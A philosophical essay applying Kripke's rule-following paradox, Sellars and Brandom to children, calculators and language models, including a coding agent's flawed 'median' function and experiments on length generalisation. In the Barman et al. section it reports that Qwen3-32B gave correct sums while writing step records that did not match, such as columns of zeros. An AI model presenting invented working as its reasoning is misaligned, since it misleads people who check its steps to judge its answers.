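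Ana could also cite a more basic rule. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. But she has counted only a finite number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*. Quounting a heap gives the same result as counting it, unless the heap was made by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the result is 5. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret that one too. If she claims to have reached a rule that nobody could reinterpret, he will ask what rules out other interpretations of it, which was his original question.

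### Why dispositions do not settle it

A more promising answer appeals to dispositions, which, unlike past use, cover many sums that Ana has never done. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, Ana would have answered 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, so perhaps her meaning plus consisted in having that disposition.

Ana's dispositions still don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that matches addition for all numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest. We can't assume that she would give the right sum for the longer numbers if she had a large enough brain and enough time, because nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do. She might go mad. It would be safer to say that she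 would give the right sum if she could carry out her intention to *add*, but this assumes that she intends to add, and the question was what makes that her intention.

Mistakes cause a second difficulty. Suppose that Ana always forgets to carry, and so is disposed to answer 75 to 47 + 38. If what she means by "plus" depends only on her dispositions, then she has correctly computed a different function, addition without carrying. People would normally say that she means plus and gets it wrong, but on a dispositional account that would be false.

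Kripke thought that nearly every objection to the dispositional account of meaning rested on the difference between a description and a norm. An account of Ana's dispositions describes what she will say, but if she meant plus, she should say 125, whatever she is about to do. Extending a regularity to cases that have not happened yet doesn't make it a norm.

The remaining reply is that meaning plus is a basic state of Ana's mind that nobody can explain in terms of anything else. Kripke's sceptic calls this desperate, because a state of a finite mind would have to contain the answers to infinitely many sums. The philosopher Crispin Wright replied that ordinary intentions are like this. Someone who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land has an intention that covers any number of trespassers, even if she has not thought about any of them individually. This is a fair defence of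 common sense about people, but it is little help in comparing people with machines, because someone who says that Ana has such a state and the coding agent does not will give no further reason.

### Calculators that malfunction

Kripke also considered whether a machine could settle the matter, briefly in the book and at greater length in unpublished lectures. The philosopher Jeff Buechner later explained these lectures, and Feser summarises them.

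Suppose Ana points to a calculator and says that by "plus" she means whatever it does. She types 68 + 57, and it displays 5. She will naturally say it is broken, but that is true only if it was running a program for addition. If it was running a program for quaddition, 5 is the right output and 125 would have been the fault. She can't settle this by saying that the calculator would have displayed 125 if it had been working properly, because "properly" again assumes that its program is addition.

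Any real machine sometimes departs from the program that people say it runs, because parts stick, melt or wear out. Wittgenstein contrasted a machine with a drawing of one in his 1939 lectures, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. The drawing leaves out the expansion or contraction of a connecting rod. When people reason about what a calculator must do, they reason about something like the drawing. The physical device can fail to match it, and nothing in the device determines which drawing it ought to match. The programmer can say which program she intended, but then the standard depends on her intention.

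An engineer who opened the calculator to see whether its circuits add or quadd would learn a lot about what it will do, but not which results count as correct. For example, a register with eight binary digits holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a circuit adds 200 and 100 in such a register, the result is 44, because the count starts again from zero after 255. The same circuit giving the same result would be making an error in a shop's till, but 44 would be correct in a program that computes a certain kind of checksum, a short number for detecting damaged data.

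*Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual definition of physical computation against Kripke and denies that the definition has to be circular. If the defence succeeds, there may be a fact about which function a machine computes. But that fact would not determine which function the machine *should* compute, since a till could compute its own function perfectly and still give customers the wrong total.

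Kripke's argument gives the charge of borrowed standards a better foundation, because it does not assume, as the earlier version did, that a standard belongs to whoever first had it. It implies that people who consider a machine by itself find no difference between its errors and its correct outputs, and that the difference appears only when they consider what a designer or user wanted. If that is right, the `median` agent not only got its standard of correctness from the user, but would have had nothing to get right or wrong without the user.

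But the same argument applies to Ana. Kripke's sceptic had already looked for a fact about her that distinguished plus from quus and found none. She has no programmer to consult, and evolution is a poor substitute, because for any program natural selection might have given her, another would have served her ancestors equally well, such as addition with an exception for numbers larger than any human will ever encounter.

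Feser takes Kripke's argument to refute the view that the mind is a program. On that view, human thoughts would be as indeterminate as the calculator's states, and he thinks they plainly are not. Someone who agrees that human thoughts are determinate can accept this argument, but Kripke's sceptic does not agree. If the only evidence is what Ana has done, thought and is disposed to do, her thoughts are as indeterminate as the calculator's states.

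### The community answer

Kripke found an answer in Wittgenstein that he called a "sceptical solution", because on this answer no fact about Ana makes it true that she means plus. The solution concerns when people are entitled to say that she means plus, and how saying so is useful to them.

Suppose a customer gives a grocer a slip reading "five red apples". The grocer counts to five, taking an apple at each number, and hands them over. Each relies on the other to go on in the expected way. People will say that Ana means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they will correct her if she says 5. If she kept giving answers like that despite being corrected, they would stop saying that she was adding, and the grocer would stop trusting her with change. The solution treats it as a basic fact about human life that people with similar training mostly go on alike, and doesn't explain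 why they do.

On this view, a person in complete isolation cannot follow a rule. In §258, Wittgenstein considers someone who has only his own impression to go by. For that person, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so Wittgenstein concludes that one cannot speak of "right" here. In a community, others can reject an answer that seems right to Ana.

If this is correct, the objection that a coding agent's standards are borrowed also applies to Ana, because neither has a standard apart from the people around them. The relevant comparison would be between how other people correct the agent and how they correct Ana.

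### Can everyone be wrong?

Critics have doubted that bringing in more people solves the problem. Simon Blackburn argued that if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right for him, then whatever seems right to a whole community is right for it. But communities make mistakes in arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places. His digits were wrong from the 528th place on, even though people accepted them for seventy years, until D. F. Ferguson recalculated them in the 1940s.

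Kripke has a partial reply. His account concerns what people are entitled to say, and he denied that it defines the correct answer as the one most people would give. On this account, people were entitled to repeat Shanks's digits in 1900 and to reject them in 1950. This explains how a community can change its mind, but it doesn't explain what Ferguson was right about, since he was surely not just the first member of a new consensus.

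Blackburn's other objection is that a community's dispositions are as finite as Ana's. All the sums that people will ever be disposed to do fit both addition and a function that differs from it for still larger numbers. This objection is strongest against Paul Horwich, who holds that facts about a community's dispositions determine what its words mean. Kripke's solution doesn't use the community's agreement to determine meaning. But if a community can do without a fact that makes plus the right interpretation, it is hard to see why one person couldn't.

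Imagine that Crusoe has been alone on his island since birth and cuts a notch in a post every morning, with a longer notch every seventh day. One day he counts only five short notches between two long ones, decides that he missed a morning, and adds the notch. He appears to have made a mistake by his own rule and corrected it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker held that a practice requires regular repetition over time, but not more than one person. Colin McGinn agreed that Wittgenstein required a rule to be followed on many occasions, but not by many people. Christopher Peacocke took the opposite view, that only public criteria can separate what is right from what seems right.

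Kripke allowed that people can call Crusoe a rule-follower, but he thought that when they do, they take him into their community and apply their own criteria to him. If willingness to apply these criteria were enough, they could accept the coding agent into their community just as easily, since it writes functions that agree with theirs.

The number of people seems to matter less than whether a response that seemed right can turn out to be wrong. Crusoe can check his first impressions to some extent, because the notches stay where he cut them. A community can check its impressions much better, because its members notice different things and have no reason to make the same mistakes. But the sceptic can still ask why a short row of notches counts against Crusoe's memory and not against the rule, and he can ask the same about any disagreement within a community.

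### Following a signpost without interpreting it

John McDowell thought Kripke had accepted a problem that Wittgenstein meant to dissolve. Right after stating the paradox in §201, Wittgenstein writes that it rests on a misunderstanding, since there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". People show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

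McDowell denies that understanding a rule means interpreting it. The paradox arises only on that assumption, because each interpretation would then need another, unless one were somehow immune to misreading. A walker who comes to a signpost normally turns the way it points, as she was taught, without considering what the arrow might mean and choosing a reading. Her turn is more than a reflex because her training introduced her to a custom in which there is a right way to go. So there are facts about what people mean, and anyone who has learned the custom can recognise them, although nobody can derive them from a description that leaves the custom out.

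McDowell's account seems closer to what Wittgenstein wrote, and it removes the need for a sceptical solution. But it describes Ana's understanding from the point of view of people who already share it, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants that understanding explained. It is also hard to apply to a machine. The `median` agent doesn't choose among interpretations of the documentation before each word it writes, but a thermostat doesn't interpret its setting either, so the lack of interpretation doesn't show that the agent is following a rule. On McDowell's account, the important difference is whether training has introduced the agent to a custom or has only caused it to produce certain outputs. The account gives no way to tell which has happened, though Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom have both tried to say what training must achieve.

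### Going on before grasping a rule

Hannah Ginsborg considers a small child who has heard "2, 4, 6, 8" and goes on with "10". The child may have no idea of adding two and be unable to say what she is doing, but she can still take "10" to be what belongs after "8", given what came before. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. It is normative because the child takes her response to be appropriate, and primitive because she can do so without knowing a rule that makes it appropriate.

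In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Ginsborg uses this idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. Ana counts as meaning addition because she is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 and, in answering, takes 125 to fit the way she has used "plus" before. A calculator may have the same disposition, but it doesn't take its output to fit anything. Ana doesn't infer from a rule that 125 fits, so the regress of interpretations does not start.

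Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on going on*, applies the same idea to the pupil who writes 1004. In her view, he goes wrong because he fails to go on in accordance with what he did before, not because he violates a rule that he or his teacher had in mind. She thinks the ability to go on with a series helps to explain how people come to grasp rules, so she doesn't try to explain that ability in terms of rules.

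But the pupil also takes his continuation to fit. He is as sure of 1004 as Ana is of 125, so this attitude cannot make one of them right and the other wrong. Ginsborg can insist that 1002 simply does accord with the earlier numbers and 1004 does not. Many people will agree, but the sceptic asked what this accord consists in, and he will say she has not answered him. Her proposal is more convincing as an account of what distinguishes a person who can be right or wrong from a device that only produces numbers.

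How much the child needs to understand is also disputed. Thornton rejects a reading on which the child has no conception of any rule. He accepts one on which she has a "local conception", which she might express with words like "go on like this". On this reading, she already grasps something general, although only by pointing to the examples in front of her.

Ginsborg's condition doesn't require a machine to state or represent a rule, but it does require the machine to take its continuation as fitting. A language model continues "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10" because it gives "10" a high probability, and expecting a number is not the same as taking it as fitting. Developers could also train the model to flag wrong continuations, and the `median` agent already treats some results as faults. A defender and a critic of the agent will disagree about whether these further responses amount to taking something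 as incorrect or are only more outputs.

### Children who count before they know how to add one

Children learn to count in an order that suits Ginsborg's account. They first learn the beginning of the number list much as they learn a rhyme, and later they can use it to count the things in a set. An adult might suppose that a child who can do this knows the general rule that every number has a next one, which is one larger.

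Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, tested whether 100 children aged four to seven could work out the successor of any number in their count list, and whether they knew that every number has a successor. Children did not generally manage both until about five and a half or six, roughly two years after learning to count sets accurately. The researchers suggested that practice in counting and a grasp of the repeating structure of number words might lead children to the general rule.

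So for about two years children continue a series correctly without having the rule an adult would use to explain what they are doing, as one would expect if going on comes before grasping rules. This is weaker evidence for Ginsborg's claim that they take each number to be *fitting*, because a child could recite the list as she recites a song. It would be stronger evidence if she objected when an adult skipped a number.

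The six-year-old wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic either, because "Every number has a next one" is also a sentence she has used only a few times. But the researchers didn't need to refute him. They decided in advance which answers would entitle them to credit a child with the rule and then looked for those answers, which is how Kripke thinks people routinely attribute meaning to one another.

### Language models and longer sums

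In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's problem to language models. They tested models on numbers longer than any in the training sums because a model's training data, like Ana's past sums, are a finite record of use.

The experiments on addition used several small language models, each trained further on 50,000 sums. Some versions also received extra information about the numbers, such as their size and final digits. One version received markers that lined up the digits in columns. The percentages below are the shares of sums whose whole answer was right.

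| Model and extra help | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number information | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

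The column markers helped most with the longest numbers, although they don't show how to add or carry. Barman and colleagues note that the markers constrain how to extend the examples in a way that the examples alone don't.

The results look like quaddition, since the models' answers match addition up to a certain point and then diverge. Barman and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. Kripke's sceptic raises the same doubt about someone who never gets a sum wrong, so neither success nor failure on longer numbers would answer him. The researchers could mark the 33-digit answers as errors only by assuming that addition was the right standard. The experiments bear more directly on the dispositional account. If a model's responses determined what it computes, Lucie-7B would be making no mistakes beyond 30 digits, just as Ana would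 have made none when she always forgot to carry.

Barman and colleagues also tested ten models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on *abstraction*, the ability to replace particular quantities with variables. The test used 214 pairs of similar problems. In one pair, the first problem says that Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the general formula for her income, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then use its own formula to solve the second problem, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%, but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

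The researchers then raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had found the right formula for 191 of the original problems. It applied 181 of those formulas correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the long ones. Much of this drop probably reflects trouble with long arithmetic rather than with formulas, because the model did only slightly better (45.3% against 43.5%) when it solved the problems with the same values but without its formula.

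In a third experiment, the prompt supplied the rule itself, explaining how to add two numbers digit by digit, and asked the model to record every step. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but its record of the steps was also right for only 24 of them. In adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the running result, then gave the correct answer, 96,460. A pupil who copies the answer and invents the working does something similar. The model's answer *accorded* with the rule in the prompt, but the model didn't reach it by *following* the steps it wrote down.

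These results are narrow in scope because the models had no tools, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning for the Qwen3 models in the abstraction and digit-by-digit tests. Larger systems that can reason or run code may do much better on the same problems. Still, the order of difficulty differed, since the children could go on counting before they had the general rule, whereas Qwen3-32B often had a correct general formula available but could not carry it out.

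### Benchmarks, calculators and live tests

Barman and colleagues also use the community answer to argue that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The two unit tests for `median`, which the averaging function also passed, are a very small record of this kind.

Schools also use frozen records, such as exams with answer keys. But Ana's teacher can explain a question, listen to an objection and correct the key, and Ana goes on to add outside exams. A benchmark without people around it lacks both the teacher and the use of the rule outside the test.

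Giving the agent a calculator would remove most of the failures with long numbers. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend a model's range, and they consider this consistent with their argument because a tool adds structure that finite examples of use do not contain. But a calculator would not answer Kripke's challenge, because whether it works correctly depends on what its makers intended it to do, and the agent still has to recognise that the task calls for addition. Shopkeepers also use machines for long sums, and people don't conclude that those shopkeepers have lost the norm of addition. They might conclude it about a shopkeeper who typed 68 + 57, saw 5 on the display and charged the customer that amount.

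A live test changes more because the cases are no longer fixed. Suppose a program generates thousands of new lists, runs the agent's `median` function on each, and compares the results with those of a function the developers trust. The averaging function would fail almost immediately, even though nobody chose these lists or recorded a judgment about them.

The *standard* could be as fixed as before. If the trusted function wrongly returns the upper of the two middle values, the test will reject correct answers on every new list of even length it generates. Similarly, more digits from Shanks would not have corrected his error. Ferguson could correct it because he recalculated the digits and other people accepted that the published ones were wrong.

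In software projects, too, people often keep revising the standard in response to new cases, so an agent's work is not checked against a fixed record. For example, a user complains that a median is too high, a maintainer finds and fixes the fault in the trusted function, and the agent's next draft has to pass the corrected test. In this example, though, the user and the maintainer do all the revising, and the agent only receives the result.

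## How does training turn a pupil into someone bound by a rule?

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) that nobody could learn a first language by learning its rules and then obeying them. To obey the rule "call a thing red only if it is red", a child has to understand it, and for that she needs a language. If she learned that language by obeying rules too, she would have needed another language in which to understand those rules, and so on without end, so she could never have started.

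Kripke's sceptic asks what makes one use of "plus" correct for someone who already talks, whereas Sellars asks how anyone starts talking at all. To avoid the regress, Sellars needed behaviour that occurs *because of* a rule although the child has no rule in mind. Behaviour that merely accords with the rules would also avoid the regress, but it isn't enough, because a child who said "red" at the right moments by chance would act in accord with them too.

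### Trainers and trainees

Sellars found a model in the dance that honeybees use to direct each other to food. The dance has a complicated pattern that no bee intends to produce. Bees dance it because natural selection favoured the tendency to do so. Sellars called such behaviour *pattern-governed*. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) explains that this behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to behave otherwise.

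People can also do the reinforcing, and then a rule is involved. Sellars distinguished a *rule of action*, which specifies what someone ought to do, such as keep a promise, from a *rule of criticism*, which specifies how things ought to be without instructing anyone. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) cites two of his examples of the second kind, that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. Clocks cannot act and feeling sympathy is not an action, but a clock that strikes at ten past is still wrong in a way that a falling piece of chalk never is.

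A trainer gets from one kind of rule to the other by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* spells this out for a dog owner:

1. Dogs ought to come when their masters call.
2. So my dog ought to come when I call.
3. It will come only if I train it to.
4. So I ought to train it.

A trained dog conforms to a rule of criticism that it doesn't understand, because its owner understood the rule and acted on it. Sellars thought that parents teach a child to say "red" in much the same way. Only the parents need to grasp the rule, so the child can begin learning to speak without already having a language.

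Ana has to learn three sorts of pattern. She has to respond to things with the right words, as when she sees three apples and says "three". She has to move correctly from some words to others, as from "three and two" to "five". And she has to act on what she says, as when she takes five apples after saying that she will. Sellars thought that the patterns of avoidance mattered most. Much of learning to talk is learning to stop saying things like "It is raining and it is not raining".

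Unlike the dog, Ana goes on to learn to talk about talking, which lets her classify and criticise what people say. According to Sellars, a learner whom others once trained and criticised can eventually train and criticise other speakers, "and even himself". Ana may also work out new standards that nobody taught her. Sellars thought that a child gropes for all these abilities at once, rather than learning to talk about things first and to criticise later.

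Unlike a beginner, a mature speaker can step back and assess an inference, but she still makes inferences without first consulting a rule. Sellars compares two men. Jones says, "All men are mortal. So, no non-mortals are men." Smith thinks that he is entitled to the first statement, that he is therefore entitled to the second, and that he will now state both. Jones has made an inference about mortality, while Smith has reasoned only about what he is allowed to say. Jones's inference is still pattern-governed, as his first words were.

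Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the nature of the moves and transitions on which his account of meaning rests. The complaint seems fair, at least for beginners. Sellars explains how a child comes to make the right noise at the right time, but he does not clearly explain what makes the noise a *move*.

### The novice's first moves

Sellars remarks briefly that a small child's utterances are sounds, and are words only "by courtesy and anticipation." The philosopher Meredith Williams made a similar idea central to her reading of Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein, Mind and Meaning* (1999) and other work. On her account, a novice doesn't yet have the competence that would make his performance a judgment or a request. Someone who has mastered the practice supplies what is missing by treating the performance as one.

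Suppose a three-year-old pushes a pawn forward one square during her father's chess game, and he replies with his knight. She knows no rules and only wanted to push something. If her push counts as a move, that is because he treated it as one. Peregrin (2014), in *Inferentialism*, uses chess to make the same point about words. A piece of wood becomes a rook when people subject it to the rules of chess, and in his view a sound becomes a meaningful word when rules give it a role. A novice's sound, like the girl's push, gets its role from other people.

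Williams holds that any child, however clever, must depend on adults in this way at first. Adults answer a toddler's "ball" with "Yes, that's a ball" or "No, that's an orange", and because they treat the noise as a naming that can be right or wrong, the child gradually becomes able to name things. At first only the adults can apply the standard, but later she can apply it without them.

But courtesy alone can't make a performance a move in a practice. People also talk to their dogs and thank voice assistants, and if being treated as a participant were enough, anything with an indulgent audience could take part. Sellars's second word, *anticipation*, helps here. Adults treat a toddler as a speaker because toddlers usually become speakers, and this treatment turns out to be misplaced if the learner never comes to do anything without it. Nobody can tell from a first performance alone whether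 it was the beginning of a practice or only a noise that someone humoured, so one has to see what the learner goes on to do.

### A parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom, Sellars's colleague at Pittsburgh, asks what more a learner would have to do. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any child, but in the passage that O'Shea (2018) quotes in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, it has no grasp of how its squawk relates to other claims. It doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". A child who has the concept can, at least in practice, tell good inferences of this kind from bad ones.

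The parrot is a poor comparison for a language model, which handles inferences of this kind fluently. The `median` agent worked out what was wrong with its function from one failed case, and it could presumably have said that a list's median never exceeds its largest item. So if the agent lacks something that Ana has, the parrot comparison doesn't show what it is. Brandom also required the learner to *treat* certain steps as good or bad, and a learner might reliably produce the good ones without doing so.

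To explain what it is to treat a step as good or bad, Brandom first rejects two accounts of norms, which he calls regulism and regularism (Maroldi 2015). According to regulism, a norm is always an explicit rule. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so each rule would need another rule for its application. Regularism identifies a norm with a regularity in what people do. But a finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as the pupil who wrote 1004 showed.

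Brandom proposes instead that norms exist first in practice, in how people respond to each other. He imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a particular kind of leaf. They have no written rule and may be unable to state one, but they beat anyone who enters without a leaf. This sanction expresses a *normative attitude*, because the community is treating the entry as incorrect. A less crude sanction might take away offenders' right to attend a festival, so that one breach makes a further action incorrect for them.

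Such attitudes give people what Brandom calls *normative statuses*, of which the basic two are commitments and entitlements. A *commitment* makes someone responsible for doing or believing something, and an *entitlement* authorises her to do or believe it. The leaf entitles its bearer to go in. Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, stresses that a person has either status only from someone's point of view, her own or another's. To *attribute* a commitment to someone is to take her to have it, and to *acknowledge* one is to attribute it to oneself. To *undertake* one is to do something that entitles others to attribute it, so people can undertake commitments they don't acknowledge. A man who accepted the king's shilling from a recruiting officer had undertaken to serve in the army, even if he thought the coin was a gift.

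### Keeping score on a sum

Making a claim, like taking the shilling, commits a speaker. She is committed to the claim and to whatever follows from it, and she may have to defend it. Brandom describes conversation as *scorekeeping*, in which each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to. When a claim is questioned, the speaker can show that it follows from other claims she is entitled to, or refer to someone else who vouches for it. To keep the demand for reasons from going on forever, people treat many claims as acceptable until somebody has grounds to challenge them.

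Suppose that Ana's teacher asks her for 26 + 47, and Ana once again forgets to carry the one.

| What happens | Ana's score for herself | The teacher's score for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that 26 + 47 is 63 | Committed and entitled to 63 | Committed to 63, which is false; entitled by default until a problem appears |
| The teacher asks for 20 + 47, and Ana says 67 | Committed and entitled to both answers | Committed to both, and also to 26 + 47 being more than 67; since these clash, entitled to neither answer as things stand |
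| The teacher asks how adding 26 can give less than adding 20 | Committed to both answers, but no longer entitled to 63 | Unchanged; Ana has to defend an answer or withdraw it |
| Ana says that she forgot the one, and that it is 73 | 63 withdrawn; committed and entitled to 67 and 73 | The same |

The teacher has been committed to 73 throughout. Ana also keeps a score for the teacher. When she hears the last question, she takes the teacher to be committed to the claim that 63 is wrong, and she could ask for reasons in return.

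The second row shows how a mistake can exist before the person who made it notices. Ana acknowledges 63 and 67, but by saying 67 she has also undertaken a commitment that rules out 63. The teacher can see this because, as Reinikainen explains in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, each scorekeeper keeps two records for everyone else, one of what they acknowledge and one of what they have undertaken. In the third row Ana's record of her own commitments changes. She now thinks she has lost her right to 63, rather than merely expecting a different number to please the teacher.

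However, MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, points out that the books record which claims a person is committed and entitled to, but not how she arrived at them. In his example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, adds that it is a Winesap and that it is red. He has defended his claim successfully even if he never inferred ripeness from anything and doesn't see how these facts support it. In the same way, Ana's final score would be the same if she had guessed 73. A teacher who wants to know whether Ana followed the rule has to ask for her working. Giving it commits Ana to further claims, but she might still be reciting steps she didn't take. Qwen3-32B did roughly this when it gave the right sum beneath a column of zeros.

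### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

For some norms, people can very nearly make something correct by agreeing on it. Reinikainen gives greeting gestures as an example. If everyone in a village takes a nod to be the proper greeting, it makes no sense to say that the whole village is wrong. If people's attitudes create normative statuses, it may seem that a whole class could make 63 correct in the same way.

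Brandom denied that sums, or claims about copper, are like this. He rejected what he called the "I–we" picture, in which the individual answers to the community and the community, or an idealised version of it, has the last word. He held that no perspective is privileged in this way. In every perspective there is a difference between what people take to be correct and what is correct, but people disagree about which claims are correct. They share "the structure, not the content" of the distinction, as he put it. Ana can distinguish the teacher's answer from the right one, just as the teacher does with hers.

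He also tried to prove that a claim's being correct is never the same as somebody's taking it to be correct. By his test, two claims have the same content only if they are incompatible with the same things. "I claim that 26 + 47 is 73" is incompatible with "Nobody has ever said anything about this sum", but "26 + 47 is 73" is not. So the two claims differ in content, even for someone prepared to assert both.

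Brandom's account improves a little on Kripke's answer about William Shanks, whose wrong digits of π people accepted for seventy years. Those people had also accepted a formula for π, which on Brandom's account committed them to whatever digits follow from it. They acknowledged Shanks's digits but were committed to different ones. When Ferguson recalculated the digits, he did more than start a new consensus, because he was right about what everyone was already committed to.

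Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that those digits follow from the formula, and Brandom's proofs do not help answer this. Reinikainen similarly objects that the proofs establish that correctness differs from anyone's opinion but leave open what determines which claims are correct. He thinks that Brandom needs the further thesis that the world itself has a conceptual structure, and that *Making It Explicit* relies on this thesis without arguing for it independently. In *Facts norms and normative facts*, a reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom maintained that his account yields an intelligible notion of objectivity but granted that there was "clearly lots of room for dispute" over whether it is objectivity enough.

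Because there is no final judge, people can also contest a norm from inside the practice. Fossen argues that scorekeeping is as much a contest as a form of cooperation, because participants always assess each other from somewhat different positions and also dispute the standards of assessment. He calls a practice *farcical* if its participants only treat it as if it created real commitments and entitlements. If a school awarded arithmetic marks for neat columns, a parent could criticise the practice as farcical by saying that the marks don't entitle anyone to claim that a child can add. She wouldn't need a standpoint outside all practices, because she could appeal to how shops and kitchens use arithmetic. But the account doesn't guarantee that she would win the dispute, or that she would be right.

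### What it takes to be bound

The first condition that might separate an apprentice from a test-checking agent was that the apprentice takes the standard as binding. Sellars and Brandom partly explain what this means, and neither requires the standard to originate with the learner. For Sellars, a pupil without a trainer would have no language in which to criticise anything. For Brandom, the dependence on others is permanent. In a passage that Houlgate (2013) quotes, he credits Hegel with the idea that it is up to me which norms I embrace: "Apart from my acknowledgement, they have no normative force over me." But other people administer the content of those norms. Ana can decide whether to play chess, but she can't decide that her bishop moves like a knight. If she could, she would have committed herself to nothing, since whatever she did would count as following the rules.

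On Brandom's view, a standard that depended on Ana alone could not bind her, so the objection that her standards are borrowed is almost backwards. The town that copied its neighbour's fire code made the code its own by adopting it. A learner would adopt a standard by coming to assess performances by it, including her own.

The early part of this story fits AI agents rather well. Sellars's definition of pattern-governed behaviour could roughly describe reinforcement learning. Developers decide how a model ought to respond, infer what they themselves ought to do, and reinforce some responses over others. The resulting code or prose is correct or incorrect at least in the way that a clock's striking is, and it has the form it has partly because people had a rule in mind. Sellars was interested in machines himself, and Akagi describes his "anthropoid robots of the future", which would print a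 record of their surroundings on tape and act on it. Sellars held that the marks on the tape would *picture* the robot's surroundings as a matter of physical fact. Akagi adds that whether the marks also meant anything, as words do, might depend on how sophisticated the robot was.

The later part, in which the trainee becomes a critic, is harder to judge. Language models already grade other models' answers and routinely comment on their own. A grader's verdict is a trained response, but for Sellars the same is true of people's inferences, which never stop being pattern-governed. A sceptic who denies that the grader is a critic therefore needs to identify something that Ana's criticisms do and the grader's verdicts don't.

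On the scorekeeping account, when Ana withdraws 63, she should also withdraw whatever she based on it, such as the total on a shopping list. Suppose that the `median` agent had written a quartile function earlier in the session that makes the same mistake with lists of even length, and that no test covers it. Once `median` passes, an agent that responds only to verdicts has no reason to change the quartile function, but one that took its first draft of `median` to be *wrong* would fix the quartile function too, or at least mention it. An apology in the output would be much weaker evidence that the agent took its draft to be wrong, because apologies are common in the text models learn from.

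If Ana takes addition to be binding, she should also assess other people's work by it, objecting to a classmate's 63 as well as her own, and eventually to her teacher's. Experiments are needed to find out whether children or models do this unprompted. She should also be able to distinguish a correct answer from an approved one, since without that distinction "You marked it right, but it's wrong" would make no sense to her.

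*Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars and the philosopher John Haugeland, adds that genuine rule-following requires *resilience*. One way to test for this is to stop rewarding the right answer, or to make it inconvenient, and see whether the learner still keeps to the standard. A pupil who carries the one only while the teacher is watching has probably learned to respond to the teacher rather than to follow the rule.

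Sellars and Brandom would disagree about how much a learner must know about her own reliability. As O'Shea explains, Sellars thought that someone who knows by looking that an apple is red must have some grasp of how reliable she is in such cases. Brandom allows another person to vouch for her. So a young child who names colours correctly but has no idea how far to trust her eyes doesn't yet know what colours things are by Sellars's standard, though she may by Brandom's, as long as a parent who knows her record can vouch for her. A developer who had measured an agent's error rate could perhaps vouch for the agent in a similar way, but that would leave open whether the agent has any standing in the practice itself.

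### Do these accounts assume what they explain?

Critics have long suspected that Brandom's account is circular, because he explains statuses by attitudes, and an attitude consists in treating a performance as correct or incorrect. Without normative words, we can say only that the hut-dwellers hit people who enter without a leaf and that the teacher frowns at 63. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom’s Theory of the Institution of Norms*, argues that talk of attitudes translates into talk of dispositions like these, so Brandom fails to distinguish norms from regularities of behaviour. A disposition to frown at certain answers is as finite as a disposition to give them, so Kripke's sceptic could say that the teacher has been frowning by the standard of quus all along.

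The other option is to say that the teacher treats 63 as *incorrect*, and that her frown can itself be appropriate or not. Brandom chooses this option. For him social practice is normative at every level, so he explains norms in terms of other norms and never reaches behaviour that is free of them. This explains how norms relate to one another but leaves open how they first arose. Sellars has a version of the same problem, since every trainer once had a trainer. The example of the bees suggests how a pattern could arise without anybody reasoning about it, but not how some creature first came to think that a pattern *ought* to exist.

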